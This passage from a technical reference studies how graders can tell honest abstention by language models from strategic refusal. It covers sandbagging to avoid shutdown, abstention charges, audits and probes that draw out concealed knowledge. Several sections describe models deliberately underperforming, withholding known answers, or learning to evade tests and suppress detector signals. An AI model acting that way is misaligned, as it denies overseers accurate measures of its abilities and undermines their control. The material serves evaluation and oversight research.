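Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, also look at the order of the scores. They simulate an agent whose goal is to score high on tests of dangerous abilities, but which is shut down if its total passes a limit. Its best strategy is often to score high at first and deliberately score lower as the total approaches the limit, whereas an incapable agent scores low throughout. They calculate how probable the observed scores would be if the agent were sandbagging and if it were incapable, then compare the two probabilities.

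The test separates the two agents almost perfectly when the limit is lenient, but it becomes nearly useless when the limit is very strict, because the capable agent then has to hold back from the start and its scores look like those of an incapable agent. The method also needs a good model of how each kind of agent would score, and the researchers have tried it only in simulations. They acknowledge that an advanced agent could anticipate the test and hold back in a way that is harder to recognize.

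### Evidence a grader can collect

The simplest useful test is to make the model answer a sample of the questions it declined. For questions with k options, α becomes (P − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), again assuming that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random. Questions without listed options are better because lucky guesses are rare. Forced answers work well for detecting a model that abstains out of habit, but they are less reliable if the model has a reason to appear ignorant, since it can give wrong answers as easily as it can abstain.

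A model that declines a question may answer it when asked again, without being forced to. When Ling and colleagues repeated the problems their models had declined, the models abstained all three times on 66.1 percent of them (by coincidence, the same figure as before). On the rest they answered at least once, and a grader can check those answers. A model could abstain every time out of ignorance, habit or strategy, so consistent abstention doesn't show the cause. Repeating the question under a different scoring rule is more informative.

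A grader also needs both questions with known answers and questions known to have none, because with only one kind, a model could look ideal by always answering or always abstaining. Ling and colleagues' models chose "Unknown" for 85.1 percent of the problems where it was correct and 34.5 percent of those where it wasn't, so their abstentions were informative despite the inflation.

The most informative questions are ones the same model has already answered correctly several times when nothing depended on the result. Suppose a grader asks 100 of these again under a consistency check, and the model declines 40. It is unlikely to be declining out of ignorance, but it could be declining out of habit. The grader can test this by removing the check and leaving the wording and the option to abstain unchanged. If the model then declines only 5, the check probably accounts for about 35 of the 40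 refusals.

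## How large a charge on abstention separates honest uncertainty from strategic refusal?

If a model withholds answers because abstaining improves its score, a grader can try to discourage this by deducting points for abstentions. Suppose it gives 1 point for a correct answer and deducts *L* points for a wrong one and *a* points for an abstention. The abstention charge *a* has been zero in most of the scoring rules so far.

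The model may also benefit from withholding an answer in a way these points don't include. Suppose its developer runs a second grader that deducts 10 points whenever it detects a contradiction. If answering a question carries a 30 percent risk of that deduction, saying "I don't know" saves the model 3 points on average. This saving is the private gain from withholding, or B.

The calculations below for flat and audited charges are original to this reference. They compare an honest model, for which B is 0, with a strategic model that has the same knowledge and a positive B. They assume that both models have accurate estimates of their chances of being right and do whatever scores best on average.

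### Two thresholds that move together

An answer still earns p − (1 − p)L on average, but an abstention now earns −a. The honest model therefore answers when

p > (L − a) / (1 + L).

With a at 0, this is Chow's rule. For the strategic model an abstention is worth B − a, so it answers when

p > (L − a + B) / (1 + L).

The two thresholds differ by B/(1 + L), which doesn't depend on the charge a, so raising the charge lowers both by the same amount.

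The charge a must also be greater than B − 1 before the strategic model answers anything. Even when the model is certain of an answer, it earns 1 point by giving it and B − a by withholding it. The table shows the thresholds when L and B are both 3.

| Charge a | Honest model answers if p is above | Strategic model answers if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | never answers |
| 1 | 0.50 | never answers |
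| 2 | 0.25 | never answers |
| 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 |

At a charge of 2.5, the strategic model starts to answer the questions it is surest of, but the honest model now guesses even when it is probably wrong. With a 20 percent chance of being right, it averages −2.2 points by answering and −2.5 by abstaining, so it answers. On the earlier test of ten questions, where the chances of being right ran from 0.95 down to 0.2, the honest model would answer all ten and make 3.75 errors on average, while the strategic model would answer three.

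The last row shows that a flat charge can work if every model has the same B. A charge of 3 cancels a private gain of 3, so the strategic model behaves as an honest one would with no charge. But a grader that can't tell the two models apart has to charge both, and that charge leads the honest model to answer everything.

### Raising the stakes

The gap between the two thresholds, B/(1 + L), shrinks as L grows. With L at 13 and the charge still at 2.5, the honest threshold is 10.5/14, or 0.75, and the strategic one is 13.5/14, or about 0.964. The honest threshold is back at its intended value, and the gap has fallen from 0.75 to 0.21.

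Adding 2.5 to every score shows why. A correct answer then earns 3.5 points, an error loses 10.5 and an abstention earns 0, which is the original rule with L = 3 and free abstention, with every score multiplied by 3.5. The strategic model's private gain is still 3 points, so it matters less by comparison.

To keep the honest threshold at a chosen t, the grader has to set a = L(1 − t) − t. Since a must also be greater than B − 1, the penalty has to satisfy

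L > (B − 1 + t) / (1 − t).

For t = 0.75 and B = 3, this means a penalty of more than 11 points per error. With the penalty of 13, the strategic model answers only when it is almost sure, so it would still answer none of the ten questions, where its best chance of being right is 0.95. Lowering the strategic threshold to 0.80 takes a penalty of 59 and a charge of 14.

B is also unknown to the grader. The grader could estimate it by asking questions the model can certainly answer correctly and raising the charge until the model answers. If that happens at a charge of 2, B is about 3. But B can differ from question to question, as the risk of contradiction does. A charge that appears only in the prompt may also have little effect, as Mohamadi and colleagues found with error penalties.

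Building the charge into training creates other problems. Because standard GRPO rescales the scores in each group, multiplying them all by 3.5 has no effect unless B is part of the same reward. If it is, the strategic threshold of 0.964 becomes the relevant one for collapse into total refusal. A model that is right 90 percent of the time would then lose by answering everything, which is one of the conditions under which training can collapse.

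Training can also overshoot. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models to judge whether programs contained bugs. Calling a program correct earned a fixed reward, and reporting a bug earned a larger one if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. When attempts to expose real bugs earned twice the fixed reward on average, the models still recognized correct programs about as often as before training. When such attempts earned three times as much, the models called only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs correct. The larger reward for exposing bugs had also changed how the models judged programs without any. A large charge on abstention could similarly teach a model to answer questions it should leave alone, even when abstaining on them would earn a higher expected score.

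### Charging only for answers the model had

A flat charge penalizes honest and strategic abstentions equally. Suppose the grader instead audits a random 10 percent of abstentions and deducts 25 points only when an audit shows that the model knew the answer. Suppose also that audits always detect withholding but wrongly flag 5 percent of the honest abstentions they check.

On average, an honest abstention then loses 0.125 points (0.1 × 0.05 × 25), while withholding a known answer loses 2.5 (0.1 × 25). With L and B at 3, the respective thresholds are about 0.72, from (3 − 0.125)/4, and 0.875, from (3 − 2.5 + 3)/4. The table shows each scheme applied to the ten questions.

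| Scheme | Honest threshold | Honest model answers | Strategic threshold | Strategic model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 3, free abstention | 0.75 | 4 of 10 | above 1 | 0 of 10 |
| L = 3, flat charge of 2.5 | 0.125 | 10 of 10 | 0.875 | 3 of 10 |
| L = 13, flat charge of 2.5 | 0.75 | 4 of 10 | 0.964 | 0 of 10 |
| L = 3, audited charge of 25 | 0.72 | 4 of 10 | 0.875 | 3 of 10 |

In general, let q be the share of abstentions that the grader audits, F the charge, d the chance that an audit detects withholding and f the chance that it accuses an honest model. The gap between the thresholds is

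(B − qF(d − f)) / (1 + L),

and it closes when

F = B / (q(d − f)).

In the example this is 3/(0.1 × 0.95), or about 32 points, which puts both thresholds at 0.71. If audits flag honest and strategic models equally often, d − f is 0 and no charge closes the gap. A flat charge is the extreme case, in which every abstention is treated as strategic.

The formula also makes an unknown B less of a problem. If this private gain could be as high as 9.5 points, the grader can set the charge at 100. The honest model then loses half a point per abstention and its threshold falls to 0.625, a real but tolerable drawback. A flat charge would have to exceed 8.5 points before the strategic model would answer any question, and at L = 3 the honest model would answer every question well before the charge got that high.

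### What an audit needs

A charge on abstention can separate honest uncertainty from strategic refusal only if the grader can get the withheld answer out of the model and check it against the correct one. Making the model answer, as Ling and colleagues did, doesn't prove that it was withholding knowledge, even if the answer is correct, because an honest model that is 60 percent sure will also be right 60 percent of the time.

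Suppose the grader again audits 10 percent of abstentions and deducts 25 points, this time for every correct forced answer. Either model now loses 2.5p points on average by abstaining, so the loss grows with its chance of being right. The honest threshold becomes 3/6.5, or 0.46, and the strategic one 6/6.5, or 0.92. A flat charge of 2.5 with an error penalty of 5.5 would produce exactly the same thresholds without any auditing.

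An audit therefore has to show that the model was sure of its answer, not just that the answer was right. Repeated correct answers from before the audit are better evidence than a single one. If attempts were independent, a model with a 60 percent chance of being right on each would get all five right 8 percent of the time. Because a model can repeat the same lucky guess, the real rate of false accusations of strategic refusal would be higher.

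A strategic model can also avoid detection by giving a wrong answer when the grader makes it answer. Researchers have had some success drawing out knowledge that a model denies having. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. A second model tried to guess the secret using various techniques. The most effective made the first model continue a text in which it had already begun to reveal the secret. Techniques that examined the first model's internal activity also helped, but less. The second model knew what kind of secret to look for. An auditor of ordinary abstentions knows this too, because the question defines it.

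Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a method that forensic psychologists use on suspects. The psychologists show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto gives a model a question with several possible answers and measures the model's internal activity at the end of each answer. He first uses questions the model is known to answer correctly to find how this activity differs between right and wrong answers. As few as ten of these questions were enough. On a new question, the answer that best fits the pattern for right answers is the one the model seems to recognize.

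Across eight open models told to hide what they knew, the method found the concealed answer with 70 to 87 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent by chance. When Dingeto used a technique that removes knowledge from a model, recognition fell to about the level seen for questions whose answers the model had never known. So the method can, to a degree, distinguish a model that is withholding an answer from one that doesn't know it.

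A usable audit has to make this distinction on each question, which is harder. Dingeto measured how often a concealed answer scores higher than an unknown one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results ranged from 0.72 to 0.93, and the highest came from combining the model's internal activity with its visible behavior. Most of these tests compared the answer the model recognized with the wrong answer it gave. An abstention contains no answer to compare, so an auditor would probably have to rely on how strongly the model recognizes any option. Dingeto used that score for questions without listed options, and the result on the same measure reached 0.78.

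These figures imply a detection rate if the scores for concealed and unknown answers both follow bell curves of the same width. The table gives the charge that closes the gap when L = 3, B = 3, 10 percent of abstentions are audited and the false accusation rate is fixed at 5 percent.

| Quality of the audit | Withholding it detects | Charge that closes the gap | Threshold for both models |
|---|---|---|---|
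| Perfect detection | 100% | 32 | 0.71 |
| Dingeto's best result (0.93) | 67% | 48 | 0.69 |
| Recognition score alone (0.78) | 28% | 128 | 0.59 |

Even the weakest of these audits does far better than a flat charge, but an honest model would occasionally lose 128 points for truthfully saying it doesn't know. All three rows also assume that the model hasn't learned to evade the audit. When Dingeto trained a model to suppress the signal, recognition dropped to the level of unknown questions, though the model kept its knowledge. Using such a detector in the reward would give a model a reason to learn to suppress the signal too.

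### Checking whether the question had an answer

Economists and political scientists have studied a related problem, in which experts pretend to know things because admitting ignorance makes them look bad. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) models a decision maker who consults one expert. Its running example is the head of an environmental agency who must decide how strictly to regulate a chemical without knowing whether it is harmful.

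The expert is competent with probability g, and the question is answerable with probability e. A competent expert learns the truth if the question is answerable. If it isn't, he learns nothing and infers that nobody knows the answer. An incompetent expert never learns anything, including whether the question was answerable. The expert sends a message to the agency head, who then sets a policy. She may later learn more and revise her opinion of him. He mainly wants her to believe he is competent.

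An honest "I don't know" is useful to her. The value of a policy is 1 minus the squared distance between the policy and the truth, where harmless is 0 and harmful is 1. If the two are equally likely, a policy of 0.5 has a value of 0.75, while a policy of 0 or 1 averages 0.5.

Backus and Little look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs that gives neither side a reason to change. They also require that experts with identical incentives behave identically, and that the agency head's beliefs be consistent with this even after a message she didn't expect. If she never learns anything further, an expert who cares only about his reputation tells her nothing useful.

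One might expect that checking his answer against the truth would solve this, but it doesn't. Take g = 0.5 and e = 0.3, with harmful and harmless equally likely, and suppose that all experts without an answer say so. After "I don't know", she puts the chance that he is competent at

g(1 − e) / (g(1 − e) + 1 − g) = 0.35/0.85,

or about 0.41. If he guesses and turns out to be right, she is sure he is competent. If he is wrong, she learns only that he had no answer, which is what he would have admitted anyway, so her belief is still at least 0.41. Guessing can help him and can't hurt him.

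Checking whether the question was answerable has a different effect, because only a competent expert knows in advance whether it is. The table gives the expected belief in the expert's competence.

| Expert without an answer | What she checks | He says "I don't know" | He guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent or not | Whether he was right | 0.41 | at least 0.71 |
| Competent | Whether the question was answerable | 0.50 | 0 |
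| Incompetent | Whether the question was answerable | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The competent expert admits ignorance, confident that the check will bear him out. The incompetent one would be exposed by a guess if the question proved unanswerable, and by "I don't know" if it proved answerable. He admits ignorance if (1 − e)g is at least e, or

e ≤ g / (1 + g).

With g = 0.5, the limit is one third. When half of all questions are answerable, incompetent experts admit ignorance only half the time, and when more than two thirds are answerable, they always guess. Full honesty is therefore easiest to achieve when most questions are hard and most experts are good. The result also requires the expert to care at least slightly about the policy. Otherwise, an expert who knows the chemical is harmful has no particular reason to say so.

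The negative result about checking answers depends on the added condition. If the agency head could treat every wrong guess as proof of incompetence, guessing would earn only 0.5 on average. With g = 0.8 and e = 0.3, admitting ignorance would earn 0.74, so experts would be honest. Backus and Little argue that she couldn't credibly do this, because she knows that a competent expert facing an unanswerable question would guess no better. A grader that has announced its scoring in advance avoids this problem because it can deduct L for every error, however competent the model seems.

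Under the better check, an expert who says "I don't know" loses reputation if the question was answerable and nothing if it wasn't, much like an audited charge on abstention. But the experts in this model lose by admitting ignorance, so their B is negative, whereas a strategic refuser gains. A question also counts as answerable if a competent expert could know the answer, even if this one didn't, so an honest but weak AI model would be charged for every gap in its knowledge. It would also start guessing if it could tell which questions were answerable, since "I don't know" would be sure to count against it on those. Incompetent experts hold back from guessing only because they can't tell which questions are answerable.

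### A payment rule for people who may skip

*Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) is about how to pay people who label images or transcribe speech online. Workers who earn a fixed amount per item tend to answer even when they have no idea. Shah and Zhou wanted a payment that makes workers skip a question when their confidence is below a threshold T and answer it otherwise. The employer mixes in G "gold standard" questions, whose answers it already knows, and bases the payment on those alone.

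Many rules have the right threshold, including the earlier scheme of full credit for a correct answer and partial credit of T for a skip, added up over the questions. To choose among them, Shah and Zhou add an axiom they call "no free lunch": a worker who attempts at least one gold question and gets every attempted one wrong receives the minimum payment. They prove that only one rule then remains. Each gold question gets a factor of 1/T if the answer is correct, 1 if the worker skips it and 0 if the answer is wrong, and

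payment = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × T^G × the product of the G factors.

With T = 0.5, three gold questions, a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 80 cents, the payment starts at 10 cents, doubles with every correct answer and drops to zero after a single error. The axiom requires the minimum payment only when every attempt is wrong, but the only rule that satisfies it pays the minimum after any wrong attempt. Answering multiplies the expected payment by p/T, so it raises that payment only if p is above the threshold T.

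The proof relies on a condition that every rule with the right threshold T must meet. With the other answers held fixed, the score for a skip must equal T times the score for a correct answer plus (1 − T) times the score for a wrong one. Substituting the scores −a, 1 and −L gives T = (L − a)/(1 + L), the honest threshold from before. So once the employer has chosen the threshold and the scores for right and wrong answers, the score for a skip is fixed.

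Shah and Zhou show that no rule can pay the minimum to workers who skip everything and still get ignorant workers to skip, because a guess could then never earn less than skipping. Their rule does keep the payment for skipping everything small. With T = 0.75, ten gold questions and a maximum of 80 cents, a worker who skips everything gets about 4.5 cents, compared with 60 cents under the rule that adds up payments. For language models, the grader can go lower by using negative scores.

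Shah and Zhou tried their rule in nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Thirty-five workers did each task under each of three schemes: ordinary pay per correct answer, the rule above, and a version with several levels of confidence. Errors among attempted questions were much lower under both new schemes, at a similar or lower total cost in most tasks. When they combined several workers' labels by majority vote, the rule with skipping usually still produced fewer errors, often half as many or fewer. They call the experiments preliminary because workers had only brief exposure to the rules. The ordinary scheme also had no option to skip, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule rather than the option itself.

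The theory assumes that workers care only about payment, but skipping also saves them time. Suppose all questions are gold, a worker expects M cents from the other questions, and skipping one is worth B cents to her. She answers only if p, her probability of being right, is above T(1 + B/M). With T = 0.5, M = 20 and B = 10, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and with M = 10 she never answers. Here too, higher stakes reduce the distortion but don't remove it.

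### When the grader can check only consistency

Without an answer key, there is no error penalty for the charge to work against. Suppose again that a grader pays r points for any answer and deducts V when it catches a contradiction, which happens with probability c. With a charge on abstention, the honest model answers when

c < (r + a) / V,

and the strategic model when c < (r + a − B)/V. The charge does exactly what a higher payment for answering would do. With r = 1, a = 1 and V = 5, an honest model answers at any risk below 0.4, whether it knows the answer or is making it up.

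Without known answers, an audit can't check whether the model is right either. The grader can still make the model answer and compare that answer with the model's other statements, but a match shows only that the model has a settled opinion. If the model believes a popular myth and has prudently abstained, the audit would treat the myth as withheld knowledge and penalize the model for it. Dingeto's detector has a milder form of the same weakness, since it needs a few questions with known answers to find its pattern. A version without labels worked nearly as well, but Dingeto still used known answers to select the pattern and measure how well it worked.

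Shah and Zhou's rule fails more obviously. If "correct" becomes "agrees with another attempt", a model that gives the same answer to everything doubles its payment on every gold question and collects the full 80 cents. Backus and Little's check holds up best, because people can often tell that a question lacks necessary information even when they couldn't answer it themselves. Someone who can't calculate a drug dose may still notice that the question leaves out the dog's weight. This makes it possible to excuse abstentions on unanswerable questions, but on answerable ones, a charge for abstaining still can't distinguish true answers from invented ones.

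Comparing answers from several workers or models doesn't make up for not knowing the correct answer. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, study students who grade each other's essays. A student can read an essay carefully or glance at its length and grammar. If everyone glances, their grades agree even though nobody has read the essay carefully. Gao and colleagues prove that no payment based only on the grades, and designed without knowing how they are distributed, can guarantee that careful grading is the most rewarding outcome for everyone. When reading takes effort, there are always situations in which all the students would be better off glancing.

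The proposed remedy is to have a teacher grade some of the essays too. Students earn a point for each grade that matches the teacher's and a flat amount for the other essays. Suppose a student's pass-or-fail grades match the teacher's 80 percent of the time after careful reading and 50 percent after a glance, and the extra effort of reading an essay carefully is equivalent to losing 0.03 points. Careful reading then gains an average of 0.3 points on each essay the teacher checks, so it is worthwhile if the teacher checks more than a tenth of them.

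For all the methods they examined, Gao and colleagues prove that rewarding agreement between students on the unchecked essays can't reduce the number of checks needed to make honesty everyone's best outcome, and may increase it. Students who all glance at the essays earn points for agreeing, so the teacher's checks have to outweigh those points as well. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) reaches a more favorable conclusion about comparing workers with each other. It measures how much checking against the truth such methods could replace, on a scale from none to all of it, and argues that the savings could be considerable where experts are expensive.

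These results concern people who must give a grade, so they don't show how large the penalty for skipping an essay should be. But they suggest where a grader with only a few known answers should use those answers. A model that can't tell which questions have a known answer has to treat every abstention as one the grader might audit.
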